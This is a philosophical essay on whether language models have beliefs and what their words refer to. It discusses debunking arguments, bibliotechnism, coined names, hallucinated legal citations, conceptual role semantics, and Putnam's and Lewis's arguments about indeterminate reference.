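In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call arguments of this type debunking arguments. They hold that such an argument works only if accepting one of the two explanations means rejecting the other, and only if the statistical explanation is the better one.

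A mechanistic explanation of a model's output may be compatible with the model having beliefs. Neuroscience can in principle explain why a historian says "1794", and few people conclude that she has no belief about the date. A sceptic must either deny that she has one or explain why models are different. Training a model to predict text may also teach it to reason. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to solve a small problem in logic, and it might learn some logic to do so.

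The statistical explanation isn't clearly better either. It is simpler, since it doesn't mention beliefs, but simplicity decides the matter only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits any output a model could produce, so it doesn't help us predict which one it will produce. If we suppose that a model believes Robespierre died in 1794, we can predict, for instance, that it will question the authenticity of a letter he supposedly wrote in 1799. A more detailed statistical theory might predict this too, but a sceptic would have to produce one.

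Other debunking arguments are meant to show that a model's history rules out understanding altogether. Bender and others argue that a model cannot understand people because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people think and want from predicting their words or from their ratings of its answers. It is hard to prove that this has not happened.

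Grzankowski and colleagues accept that debunking sometimes works. When a model reports feeling pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text are plausibly a rival explanation to its being in pain. They think belief is different because it may require much less. On a minimal account, which they take from Jerry Fodor, a belief is an inner state that has content and plays the usual causal role of a belief. They call this "F-belief" and think it could be a real mental state even if human belief involves more. They offer the claim that models have F-beliefs only as a working hypothesis, and Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure whether models' states play the usual causal role.

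Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and defend the view that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They argue that completing text doesn't mean it only completes text, just as a van Gogh painting is more than the pigment and oil it is made of. They also consider a sceptic who claims that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. If "everything" includes understanding questions and changing its mind, the sceptic has admitted that the model does these things. If it doesn't include them, the sceptic has assumed that the model doesn't do them, which is the point in dispute.

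This argument is too quick, because the sceptic can try to explain only the sequence of words the model produces and leave open whether producing it involves any understanding. Someone who explains how a ventriloquist's dummy appears to talk neither admits that the dummy talks nor assumes that it doesn't. Grzankowski and colleagues have the better reply, because they allow the sceptic this neutral starting point and ask whether the statistical explanation is superior.

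Cappelen and Dever also discuss the objection that ChatGPT has no causal connection to the world. They class it among their "games of lack", in which a sceptic claims that ChatGPT lacks something and that a mind must have it. The objection works only if both claims are true, and the first seems to be false for a model trained on text, since human writing links Robespierre to its weights. A sceptic could insist on a more direct connection, but would then need a reason that didn't also rule out living historians having beliefs about Robespierre.

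None of these replies to the debunkers shows whom a model's beliefs are about. A model trained on Twin Earth's identical texts about a different revolutionary would treat the letter from 1799 with the same suspicion. Attributing a belief to the model may help predict what it will do, but adding that the belief is about our Robespierre doesn't improve the prediction. The reason to think the belief is about him has to come from the history of the training text.

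## Can a model have beliefs about things that its training text never named?

The history of the training text can explain why "Robespierre" in a model's output refers to Robespierre, because people had already used the name for him. But a model can also make up a name, which has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald argue that such names are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. They first defend a view that denies this, then look for outputs that the view cannot explain.

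### How a new sentence could inherit its meaning

Bibliotechnism is the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Alison Gopnik and her co-authors compared models to libraries, and Lederman and Mahowald made the second claim explicit. If bibliotechnism is true, any meaning in a model's text must come from people. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has basic meaning because an agent with beliefs and intentions produced it directly. The printed copies have derivative meaning because they are causally connected to what she wrote.

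Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, which copying alone can't explain. Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs. A program that picks each word by looking up what followed the previous 999 words in its source text will in practice just copy that text. A program that picks single words at random also copies, one word at a time, so each "Shakespeare" it outputs still refers to the poet. But its strings of words are almost always gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald judge that even if it output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put the words in that order.

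So a new sentence needs a further connection to the source that explains why its words belong together. Suppose a program takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another name chosen at random. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564" it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever considered that claim, but it is meaningful and false. The program reliably keeps the original sentence's grammatical structure, so the new sentence gets its structure from the original sentence and its words from the source.

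Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models pass on intelligibility, where a sentence is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Keeping the grammar is not enough in general, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Their rough test for passing on intelligibility is whether a model would reliably produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, but not after training on gibberish. Current models seem to pass. They often get facts wrong, but this doesn't matter here, since a false sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

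The test concerns what a model preserves, regardless of how it does so. A program that learned only which letters tend to follow which could still produce meaningful words if it reliably turned a source made of words into an output made of words. A bibliotechnist can use this to answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's complaint that models process tokens chosen for their frequency rather than their meaning.

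### Two names without a past

The account explains new sentences made of old words, but not new names. In one of Lederman and Mahowald's examples, ChatGPT made up the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who seems to be Robespierre. Their prompt told it never to reveal who it was, so that the user could guess. In the other example, a model names the parts of a picture it has typed. Lederman and Mahowald do not report testing this, but they cite earlier work in which models drew pictures by writing code and then identified and changed parts of them.

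They call the difficulty the novel reference problem. It can be set out as follows:

1. If bibliotechnism is true, a name in a model's output refers only if it inherits its reference from people.
2. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, and the names of the picture's parts refer to those parts.
3. These names do not inherit their reference from people.
4. So bibliotechnism is false.

The output doesn't quite establish the second premise about Robespierre. In the text, Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet against the monarchy, which suits the journalist Camille Desmoulins better, though he was guillotined almost four months before Robespierre fell. Much of the rest fits Saint-Just. If "Marion Starlight" were just short for the description around it, the name might refer to nobody. It refers to Robespierre only if the model had settled on him, and a model could write such a passage without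 settling on anyone, then give whichever answer fitted when the user asked. This problem doesn't arise for the picture, because its parts are visible on the screen.

Most of the argument concerns the third premise. Lederman and Mahowald consider four points, besides the training text, where people's intentions might give a coined name its reference.

Perhaps people who rated the model's answers during training connected its words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models trained without this feedback still produce meaningful text. They conjecture, but do not test, that these models could also coin names well enough.

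The names a chatbot produces might get their meaning from its makers' intentions. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading still stands for that temperature because the thermometer's makers intended the numbers to work that way. A chatbot's makers might have a similarly general intention about names. But suppose Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. On this account, only Team B's model would produce meaningful names, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* would presumably accept this result, since it holds that an accidental duplicate of a chatbot tells nobody any truths.

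The user who asked for a made-up name may have intended it to refer to whomever the answer described best. To remove that intention, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a random process that happens to produce the same prompt. They think the model's "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. This case is hard to judge because, on their own account, a sentence produced by chance has no meaning, so nobody would have asked the model to do anything.

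Cappelen and Dever hold that a model's words mean whatever would give their interpreters the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for a bibliotechnist, but they object with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain" to English speakers. People could learn about the weather from this frog, but its croak is not the English word. Cappelen and Dever might answer that people would learn from the croak as they learn of a fire from smoke, without interpreting it as language. They would then have to explain why reading a model's output is different, and Lederman and Mahowald say only that more work is needed.

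These replies remove only one human source at a time. A model given a random prompt still has creators and readers, and somebody still writes the prompt for the model that Team A builds. A bibliotechnist can therefore say that any one of the sources is enough. To rule that out, Lederman and Mahowald would need a case with no human source, such as a model trained without human feedback, built only to measure probabilities, that receives a random prompt and produces text nobody will read. It is much less obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone in that case. They could fairly ask what the different sources have in common, but their examples do not show that a coined name can refer without any help from people.

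A bibliotechnist can also deny the second premise. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for saying that most of a model's text is meaningful but its coined names are not. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* denies that any of the text is meaningful. Fintan Mallory's fictionalism is another option. Millière and Buckner describe it as the view that a model's outputs are literally meaningless but users can treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. This view fits "Marion Starlight" rather well, since the user had set up a guessing game.

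### What interpretationism adds

On Kripke's theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular individual. If models have intentions, "Marion Starlight" is no longer a problem, because the model intended to use the name for Robespierre, or for whomever "Robespierre" refers to, as a novelist might when inventing a pseudonym for a real politician. Lederman and Mahowald think that interpretationism, which attributes attitudes wherever they explain behaviour well, gives a reason to say that models have intentions. This view is a rival to bibliotechnism, which denies that models have attitudes, although Millière and Buckner describe it as an extension.

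Lederman and Mahowald use three criteria for whether an explanation of behaviour is good enough:

- **Accuracy:** its predictions are mostly right.
- **Power:** it makes predictions in many different circumstances, and those circumstances can be identified without already knowing what the system will do.
- **Tractability:** its predictions are easy to work out.

Saying that an apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground is a tractable explanation, but it has no power, because we can't tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it fall. Gravity is a better explanation. But if we say that a woman bought coffee because she wanted some, we can easily predict that she won't want more after four cups and may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Interpretationists consider the three criteria together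 and conclude that the woman has desires and the apple does not.

An explanation can seem better than it is. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, has no beliefs, though it might convince someone for an hour that it does. We can conclude this because there is a better explanation of its behavior: it looks up stock replies. With that explanation, we can also predict its odd mistakes.

Lederman and Mahowald compare two ways to explain a language model's replies about Lu, the professor of French history. An explanation in terms of the model's weights would be correct but hopelessly complicated. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such professors. Beliefs can help explain some mistakes too. If the model says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, supposing that it believes this lets us predict that it will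 also put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu constantly contradicted each other, it would no longer be useful to suppose that it had beliefs about Lu. If this happened on every subject, interpretationists would say that the model has no beliefs at all.

But we can also explain what the model writes without attributing beliefs to it or describing its weights. We might suppose that it writes what a well-informed person would write if Lu were a professor of French history. This explanation is as easy to use as Lederman and Mahowald's and makes the same predictions about Lu, but it attributes the beliefs to an imaginary writer. Interpretationists can answer that a system has the beliefs if it reliably writes what an informed believer would write, since their view requires nothing more. Someone who isn't already an interpretationist has no reason to accept that answer.

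Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion is conditional in any case. They claim that interpretationists may hold that models have attitudes, and that the coined names provide some evidence that they do. How much evidence depends on whether a name could get its reference in another way. Let A be the hypothesis that models have attitudes and R the claim that their coined names refer. By Bayes' theorem,

P(A | R) = P(R | A) P(A) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | not-A) P(not-A)].

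Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with P(A) = 0.2 and P(R | A) = 0.9. If she thinks coined names would probably not refer without attitudes, so that P(R | not-A) = 0.3, then accepting R raises her confidence in A to about 0.43. If she instead expects philosophers to find a theory of naming that does not require intentions, so that P(R | not-A) = 0.8, her confidence rises only to about 0.22. Lederman and Mahowald mention some possible starting points for such a theory, including Henry Jackman's work on how later use can affect what a word meant earlier. Applied here, the idea might be that "Marion Starlight" comes to refer to Robespierre once the user guesses him and keeps using the name.

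### Having someone in mind

Intending to use a name for someone is a fairly sophisticated state, and a simpler one might be enough. According to Millière and Buckner, Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) suggests that new names could depend on "basic reference", a prelinguistic ability to think of a particular object. A model might exercise this ability by processing its inputs and the text it has already generated.

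The idea of having a thing in mind goes back to Keith Donnellan. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, counts Pepp among the "neo-Donnellanians", who reject Kripke's view that a name refers to something because its use traces back to when someone introduced the name. If a name instead refers to whatever the speaker has in mind, a coined name is no harder to explain than an old one, and "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre if the model had him in mind.

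*What Determines the Reference of Names?* (Pepp 2016) separates the claim that names refer through speakers' thinking of things from the claim that thinking of a thing requires a way to work out which thing it is. If the first can be true without the second, a model could have Robespierre in mind even if it couldn't tell him from Saint-Just and the facts it produced fit Saint-Just almost as well. Something else would then have to make Robespierre the person it had in mind, and the obvious candidate is a causal connection to him.

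An account of basic reference must also exclude photocopiers, since they process their inputs too. Perhaps the model has Robespierre in mind because it has an inner state that carries information about him and that led it to write the name. That would raise the questions about sources and selection that arise for any representation. In the talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp argues that the meaning of models' text comes entirely from the language they use, not from any beliefs or intentions of their own. This works for "Robespierre" but not for "Marion Starlight", because English had no such name for him. So the two proposals are compatible only if having a thing in mind is neither a belief nor an intention.

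If it is neither, Pepp's suggestion weakens Lederman and Mahowald's argument, because a coined name could refer even if the model had no attitudes. But basic reference would then not be enough for a singular belief, because it could explain why a belief, if the model has one, is about Robespierre, but not why the model believes anything.

### Which link is missing?

In both examples the name has no past, but the model is still connected to the thing it names. The table separates the two.

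| Name | Had anyone used it for this thing before? | What connects the model to the thing? |
|---|---|---|
| "Robespierre" | Yes | Writing about him in the training text |
| "Marion Starlight" | No | The same writing |
| A name for part of a new picture | No | The model drew it |
| "Lu", the user's real neighbour | Yes | The user's message |
| "Marion Starlight", coined by the duplicate | No | Nothing |

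Lederman and Mahowald's argument relies only on the middle column, because any name that people have not used before is a problem for bibliotechnism. A claim that a model can have beliefs about things it has no history with would depend on the last column, and both of their examples have an entry there. A philosopher who thinks that singular beliefs require some causal link can accept everything they say about coined names.

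Suppose a user gives the duplicate Lederman and Mahowald's prompt, which does not name Robespierre and so does not accidentally connect the duplicate to him. The duplicate outputs the same text about Marion Starlight as its trained twin. But on any theory that requires a link to the person, its "Marion Starlight" does not refer to Robespierre, however well the description fits him. Now suppose the user asks it to draw a house out of typed characters and name the windows. The duplicate is connected to these windows exactly as its twin would be, because it has just produced them and processes their characters as it continues writing. If singular belief requires only contact, the duplicate could have beliefs about the windows before it has any about Robespierre. If singular belief also requires an inner state that acquired a function through learning, the duplicate has no beliefs about either.

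Of Lederman and Mahowald's examples, the picture is the stronger one against bibliotechnism. It is less useful for testing whether a belief needs a causal link to the thing it is about, because any system that draws a picture is causally connected to it.

Interpretationism also doesn't easily explain how the duplicate could have beliefs about Robespierre in particular. On this view, behaviour alone determines which attitudes a system has, and the duplicate behaves just like its twin, so it intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to someone. But the three criteria don't determine whom, since a belief about Robespierre's counterpart on Twin Earth would explain its behaviour equally well. An interpretationist could add a rule for choosing between Robespierre and his counterpart, for example that beliefs are about whatever typically causes them. Davidson, whom Lederman and Mahowald cite as an interpretationist,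 did something like this, and he denied that Swampman has thoughts. Under a rule like his, the duplicate's behaviour would not be enough to give it beliefs about Robespierre.

### A neighbour in a prompt

When a user describes a real neighbour called Lu, the name passes from people who know Lu to the user, and from the user to the model. By the standard Mandelkern and Linzen apply to Luke and Peano, that is enough for "Lu" in the model's reply to refer to Lu, provided the model counts as a member of the user's speech community. Models also take up new names readily. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tested models that accept images and found that they used made-up names from the prompt most often for unfamiliar objects and least often for things they already had a word for.

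Most of what the model goes on to say about Lu does not come from Lu. The user says only that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model guesses that Lu holds office hours from writing about other professors. People make similar guesses. If a friend mentions that her new neighbour is a dentist, you will assume that the neighbour went to dental school, and this seems to be a belief about the neighbour, although it rests on what you know about dentists. So the model's belief need not be merely descriptive, a belief that whoever fits the user's description holds office hours. General knowledge about professors is not a rival source to Lu in the way that a second person called Lu would be.

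Geirsson's stricter standard would rule out both beliefs. The difference is that you may remember the dentist next month, but the model usually loses its link to Lu when the conversation ends.

If the user had made Lu up, attributing beliefs to the model would explain its replies equally well, but the beliefs would not be about anyone. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria can support at most the claim that the model believes something in both conversations. Whether it believes something about a particular person depends on whether Lu really lives on the user's street.

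### Names for nothing

Sometimes a model produces a name that refers to nothing. A lawyer named Lee once cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a language model had invented. The citation looked just like a reference to a real decision and took up a court's time, but there was no decision for it to refer to. In the blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea asks what such a citation can be about.

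The philosopher Alexius Meinong held that there are objects that do not exist, such as the golden mountain, and that people can think about them. A Meinongian could say that the model has a belief about a non-existent case. This makes it too easy to have an object for one's belief, since every invented citation would supply one. Bertrand Russell avoided such objects by treating apparent references to them as general claims. On his approach, the model's statement comes to something like

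∃x (Cx ∧ ∀y (Cy → y = x) ∧ Hx),

where C means "is a decision called *Matter of Bourguignon*" and H means "held what the model says it held". In words, there is exactly one decision with that name, and it held such-and-such. The claim is meaningful and false, because nothing satisfies C. A model that believed it would have a descriptive belief, and anotherpanacea leans towards Russell's treatment.

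A model might instead have a belief of singular form that lacks an object, as Le Verrier did about Vulcan. The difference would show in how the model uses the name. If it invents a judge, a date and a holding for the case, then relies on all of them when the user asks whether the decision is still good law, it is treating them as facts about one thing. But within a conversation, it can do this by drawing on its own earlier text. If a fresh conversation produces a different judge and holding, the model probably had no lasting file on the case, and an interpretationist would have little reason to say that it believed in the case before writing the citation.

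The model may also never have had a belief about the case. It can produce a citation because legal writing usually has one at that place, just as a person can fill a pause with "as they say" without believing that anyone says it. anotherpanacea points out that models do learn from text that racehorses belong with zoology and Pegasus with mythology. An invented citation is harder to catch this way because it looks just like a real one. A model connected to a database of cases could check whether the case exists. If it found a decision, it would then have a link to it, much as a user's message gives it a link to Lu.

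Suppose that a court really had decided a case called *Matter of Bourguignon*, that the training text contained nothing about it, and that the model invented the citation and got the holding right by luck. This could happen with an ordinary trained model, and the model would come closer to having no link to the decision than in either of Lederman and Mahowald's examples. It would have written the same words if the court had never decided the case, though a lawyer who looked up the citation would find the case and think the model had known about it. At most, the model would have a true descriptive belief that there is a decision with that name and that holding. The real decision would make this belief true, but the belief wouldn't be about that decision.

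## Without a history, could the structure of a model's concepts settle what they are about?

The duplicate, whose weights match a trained model's by pure chance, has no link to Robespierre, but it has the same internal organisation as the trained model. Both connect "Robespierre" with "Jacobin", "the Terror" and "1794", and both use these connections to answer questions. If this organisation settled what a concept is about, a model could have beliefs about Robespierre without any history with him.

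### Meaning from relations between concepts

Conceptual role semantics is the view that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, including the inferences a thinker makes with it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably already have some meaning of this kind. One of their examples is the postage stamp, which is, very roughly, something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. If a country made its stamps out of clear glass, or made them larger than a house for very large packages, we would still recognise them as stamps. We hadn't thought of these possibilities when we learned the word, so its meaning can't come from a list of the things it applies to. When people began to pay by credit card, they knew at once that they could buy stamps that way, because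 the concept of a stamp depends on the concept of payment.

This is also a reply to Bender and Koller, whose octopus has never seen a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill point out that many words are meaningful without standing for any object, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine". People can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live, although there is no such king. Most people who understand *f* = *ma* know how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another but can say little about what forces ultimately are. If meaning comes from such relations, a model can learn a good deal of it from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements.

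They also cite experiments, including one which found that models' states for colour words mirror the relations between colours. Other researchers matched word representations from different languages well enough to translate between them, without a list of which words meant the same. However, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role semantics has traditionally required more than similarity, since a thinker must also be sensitive to how concepts combine and what follows from what. A model could represent Danton and Robespierre as similar and still fail to infer, from "Danton died before Robespierre", that Robespierre outlived Danton.

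Piantadosi and Hill hold that nobody can tell what a system means from its training data or its architecture, only from how its internal states relate to one another. The duplicate's states relate to one another exactly as the trained model's do. Piantadosi and Hill do not discuss duplicates, but their view implies that if these relations give "justice" its meaning in the trained model's output, the word means the same thing in the duplicate's.

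### Why "Robespierre" is harder than "justice"

Anything that fills the role of a postage stamp is a postage stamp, but a name is supposed to pick out one person, and more than one person could fit the role associated with it. If Robespierre had died as a child, and another lawyer from Arras had dominated the Committee of Public Safety and gone to the guillotine in 1794, historians might have written much the same books, but the books would have been about the other lawyer.

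The same difficulty hardly arises for "justice". People disagree about what justice requires, but it is hard to imagine something else the word might have stood for that has all the same relations to fairness, punishment and desert. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) makes a related point about theories of mental content. He contrasts theories that appeal to the information a state carries with theories that appeal to how the system uses it, which include conceptual role theories. He thinks use-based theories work better for abstract concepts such as democracy, but often leave a lot unsettled.

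Piantadosi and Hill claim that a thinker whose concepts are related in the right way can determine reference. This is plausible for "postage stamp", since anyone who knows what stamps do can tell them from other things, but not for a name whose role fits two people. Piantadosi and Hill also treat reference as an optional part of a word's full role, relevant to some concepts and not others, and it is surely relevant to "Robespierre". But if the role of "Robespierre" includes standing for a particular man, the role is not purely internal, and the duplicate may not have all of it.

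The work on colour suggests something similar. Piantadosi and Hill report that models could match the structure of their colour concepts to the structure of real colours after seeing a few examples that connected words to things. The structure let the models learn a lot from those examples, but the examples still had to come from outside.

### The permutation argument

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument is more general than the worry about a second Robespierre. It can be used against a system with any number of true beliefs, and it doesn't require a second planet.

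Let *D* be the set of things that names could stand for. An interpretation *I* assigns each name *n* a thing *I*(*n*) in *D*, and each predicate *F* a set *I*(*F*) of things in *D*. The sentence "*Fn*" is true under *I* if and only if *I*(*n*) ∈ *I*(*F*). For example, "Robespierre was a lawyer" is true under *I* if the thing assigned to "Robespierre" is in the set assigned to "was a lawyer".

Now take a permutation π, which shuffles the things in *D*. It sends each thing to some thing in *D*, never sends two things to the same place, and leaves no place empty. We can use π to define a new interpretation *J*:

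*J*(*n*) = π(*I*(*n*))

*J*(*F*) = {π(*x*) : *x* ∈ *I*(*F*)}

Every sentence "*Fn*" has the same truth value under both interpretations:

1. Suppose "*Fn*" is true under *I*. Then *I*(*n*) ∈ *I*(*F*), so π(*I*(*n*)) ∈ *J*(*F*). Since *J*(*n*) = π(*I*(*n*)), "*Fn*" is true under *J*.
2. Suppose "*Fn*" is true under *J*. Then π(*I*(*n*)) = π(*x*) for some *x* in *I*(*F*). Since π never sends two things to the same place, *I*(*n*) = *x*. So *I*(*n*) ∈ *I*(*F*), and "*Fn*" is true under *I*.

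The proof for a relation *R* is the same, except that we shuffle pairs:

*J*(*R*) = {(π(*x*), π(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *I*(*R*)}

For example, let *D* contain only Robespierre, Danton and Marat. Marat died in July 1793, Danton in April 1794 and Robespierre in July 1794. Under the ordinary interpretation, "outlived" therefore applies to (Robespierre, Danton), (Robespierre, Marat) and (Danton, Marat). Let π send Robespierre to Danton, Danton to Marat and Marat to Robespierre. Under *J*, "Robespierre" then stands for Danton, "Danton" for Marat and "Marat" for Robespierre. "Outlived" applies to (Danton, Marat), (Danton, Robespierre) and (Marat, Robespierre).

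| Sentence | Pair under *I* | Pair under *J* | Truth value under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robespierre outlived Danton" | (Robespierre, Danton) | (Danton, Marat) | True |
| "Robespierre outlived Marat" | (Robespierre, Marat) | (Danton, Robespierre) | True |
| "Danton outlived Marat" | (Danton, Marat) | (Marat, Robespierre) | True |
| "Marat outlived Robespierre" | (Marat, Robespierre) | (Robespierre, Danton) | False |

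Sentences with "not", "and" or "everyone" keep their truth values too, because their truth depends on simpler sentences like these and on which things are in *D*. Adding more people or facts doesn't settle what the concepts are about, since we can shuffle the larger set in the same way.

We can apply the argument to a language model by assigning things to its internal states instead of to names. Shuffling the assignment doesn't change any of the model's weights, activations or inferences. So if one assignment fits the model's internal structure, many others fit it equally well, and under most of them the state we associate with Robespierre stands for something else.

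According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not accept that reference is this indeterminate. He used the argument against metaphysical realists, who think that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could give it, might be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, agrees that the conclusion about reference is absurd, but he rejects a different premise, that the only limit on what our words refer to is that our total theory should come out true. Structure alone doesn't rule out that "Robespierre" stands for Danton and "outlived" for some relation that Danton bears to Robespierre, though this is hard to believe, so something has to be added to the structure.

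### Adding detail

A model's information about Robespierre may be detailed enough to fit only him, and Lewis thinks descriptions often fix reference in this way. In his example, a detective attributes several crimes to one unknown person, whom he calls "Jack the Ripper". The name then refers to whoever committed those crimes, or to whoever comes closest to fitting that description if the detective is wrong about some of them. If the detective believes a couple was responsible, he can introduce "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" together and explain each name partly by its relation to the other.

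But the detective can do this only because words such as "murdered" already mean something. Lewis considers someone who tries to introduce a whole language at once by stipulating that its words refer to whatever would make the speaker's total theory true. Almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true under some interpretation, so the stipulation would do little to settle what the words refer to.

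The duplicate is in this situation because the random process produced all of its weights together, so none of its words had a meaning before the others. However much detail we add about Robespierre's speeches, clothes and enemies, every added word also needs an interpretation. A description can therefore pick out Robespierre for the duplicate only if something else has already given the duplicate's general words their meaning.

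### Preferring natural properties

Lewis's own solution concerns the things words refer to. He thinks that some things and classes are more natural than others, because real similarities and differences mark their boundaries. Silver things form a fairly natural class. The coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe do not make up a natural object, though he can still refer to all of them together. The best interpretation balances making the theory true against assigning natural things to its words.

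This rules out the shuffled interpretation of "outlived". One person outlives another by dying later, which is a fairly natural relation. The shuffled relation is much less natural, because to explain it we have to say which man π sends where. Putnam would object that Lewis has only added a theory about "natural" to the total theory, and that we can shuffle the reference of "natural" too. Lewis replies that an interpretation must actually assign natural properties, not just make the theory about them true.

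The preference for natural properties doesn't depend on the thinker's past, so it could apply to the duplicate. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) discusses Kripke's example of "quaddition", an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain limit. Suppose nothing a person has ever calculated or said settles whether she means addition or quaddition by "plus". Lewis says she means addition by default, because it is the more natural operation, and she would have to do something special to mean quaddition. If he is right, the duplicate's "plus" could also mean addition, and its "outlived" could mean outlived.

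The solution has drawbacks. Van Fraassen (1997) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that it requires classes to be divided into arbitrary and natural ones independently of us. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2015) finds implausible commitments in Lewis's own use of naturalness, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the standard interpretation of his theory. Even if the solution works as Lewis intended, it does not settle whom "Robespierre" refers to.

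Suppose a distant planet is an exact copy of Earth, with its own French Revolution, and let π swap everything on Earth with its counterpart there. One person outlived another if and only if their counterparts did, so the image of "outlived" under π is still the relation of outliving. Every other general word also keeps its ordinary meaning. The only change is that "Robespierre" now stands for the other planet's Robespierre. Lewis's preference for natural properties gives us a reason to interpret the name as referring to a man rather than to a man-shaped region of air that follows him around, but no reason to pick one of two men who are exactly alike.

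As far as anyone knows, there is no copy of Earth, so a description in general terms may fit only Robespierre. If it does, the duplicate could use it to pick him out, but whether it succeeded would depend on what else exists in the universe. If astronomers discovered a copy of Earth, a description that fit both Robespierre and his counterpart there would pick out neither. Yet historians would not conclude that their beliefs about Robespierre had never been about one man in particular.

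Lewis allows descriptions to mention the speaker's own situation, for example "on this planet". If the duplicate is running on a computer on Earth, such a description would exclude the other Robespierre by using the duplicate's present location but not its past. But structure alone would not settle which man is meant, because the same weights running on the other planet would pick out the other man. The duplicate would also have to represent the planet it is on as "this planet", and it isn't obvious what would make a pattern of activations do that.

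### Requiring a causal link

Another reply is that an interpretation must respect the causal connections between a thinker and the world. It is wrong to interpret a trained model's "Robespierre" as standing for Danton, or for a man on a copy of Earth, because the uses of the name in the training text trace back to Robespierre.

Putnam's objection is again that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, which we can reinterpret like any other. Lewis thinks this objection fails, and the duplicate helps to show why. Asked how names work, the duplicate might output a good summary of Kripke's theory, ending with the claim that its own word "Robespierre" is linked to the man through many earlier writers. Its trained twin would output the same words. But only the twin has a chain of uses behind its word, and it would have that chain even if it never output anything about chains. So the chain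 itself, rather than a theory about it, could settle what "Robespierre" refers to.

Requiring a causal link explains reference well for the trained model, but it makes reference depend on history again. Before anyone has used the duplicate, no causal chain runs from Robespierre to any of its states, so no interpretation on which it refers to him meets the requirement. Lewis considers a similar case, a brain in a vat that has never had any contact with Vienna. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" does not refer to the city. It might refer instead to the part of a computer program that causes the brain to use the word. The duplicate lacks even this kind of substitute, because no part of the process that set its weights corresponded to Robespierre.

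Chalmers notes that some theories base content on correlations in a system's current environment. This kind of causal link might make the duplicate's "Robespierre" state about Robespierre even though the duplicate has no history with him. The state would become active if a user typed the name, and most users who type it are talking about him. But the proposal still depends on the history of the people around the duplicate, since they are talking about Robespierre only because their own use of the name has a history.

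Lewis prefers to put the causal link into a description, such as "the person from whom I got this name in such-and-such a way". If that is the duplicate's only description of Robespierre, putting the link there makes no difference, because nobody fits the description. But Lewis also lets different kinds of description work together, and accepts the best candidate when nothing fits perfectly. Robespierre might be the best candidate if the duplicate's other information about him counted for enough, even though he isn't the source of the name.

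### Making sense of behaviour

Lewis accepted a version of interpretationism, but he argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that behaviour alone determines almost nothing about a system's attitudes.

Lewis's argument resembles the permutation argument, but it shuffles possible worlds instead of people. Let *C*(*w*) be the probability that a system gives to a possible world *w*, and let *V*(*w*) be how desirable it finds *w*. An interpretation explains the system's behaviour if the system always does what has the highest expected value according to *C* and *V*, given its evidence. Suppose that two worlds are alike in all the evidence the system ever receives and in everything it ever does. We can then swap their values of *C* and *V* without changing how well the interpretation explains the behaviour.

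For instance, let *w*₁ be a world where Robespierre died in 1794. Let *w*₂ be a world where he secretly escaped and another man died in his place, but where the surviving evidence is the same. A chatbot answers "1794" in both. On the ordinary interpretation, it gives *w*₁ a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, because its answer is true there, and gives *w*₂ a probability of 0.1 and a value of 2. Together these worlds contribute

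0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

to the expected value of answering "1794". If we swap the numbers, they still contribute 9.2. But now the chatbot believes that Robespierre escaped, and it prefers giving false answers to giving true ones. The two interpretations predict exactly the same output.

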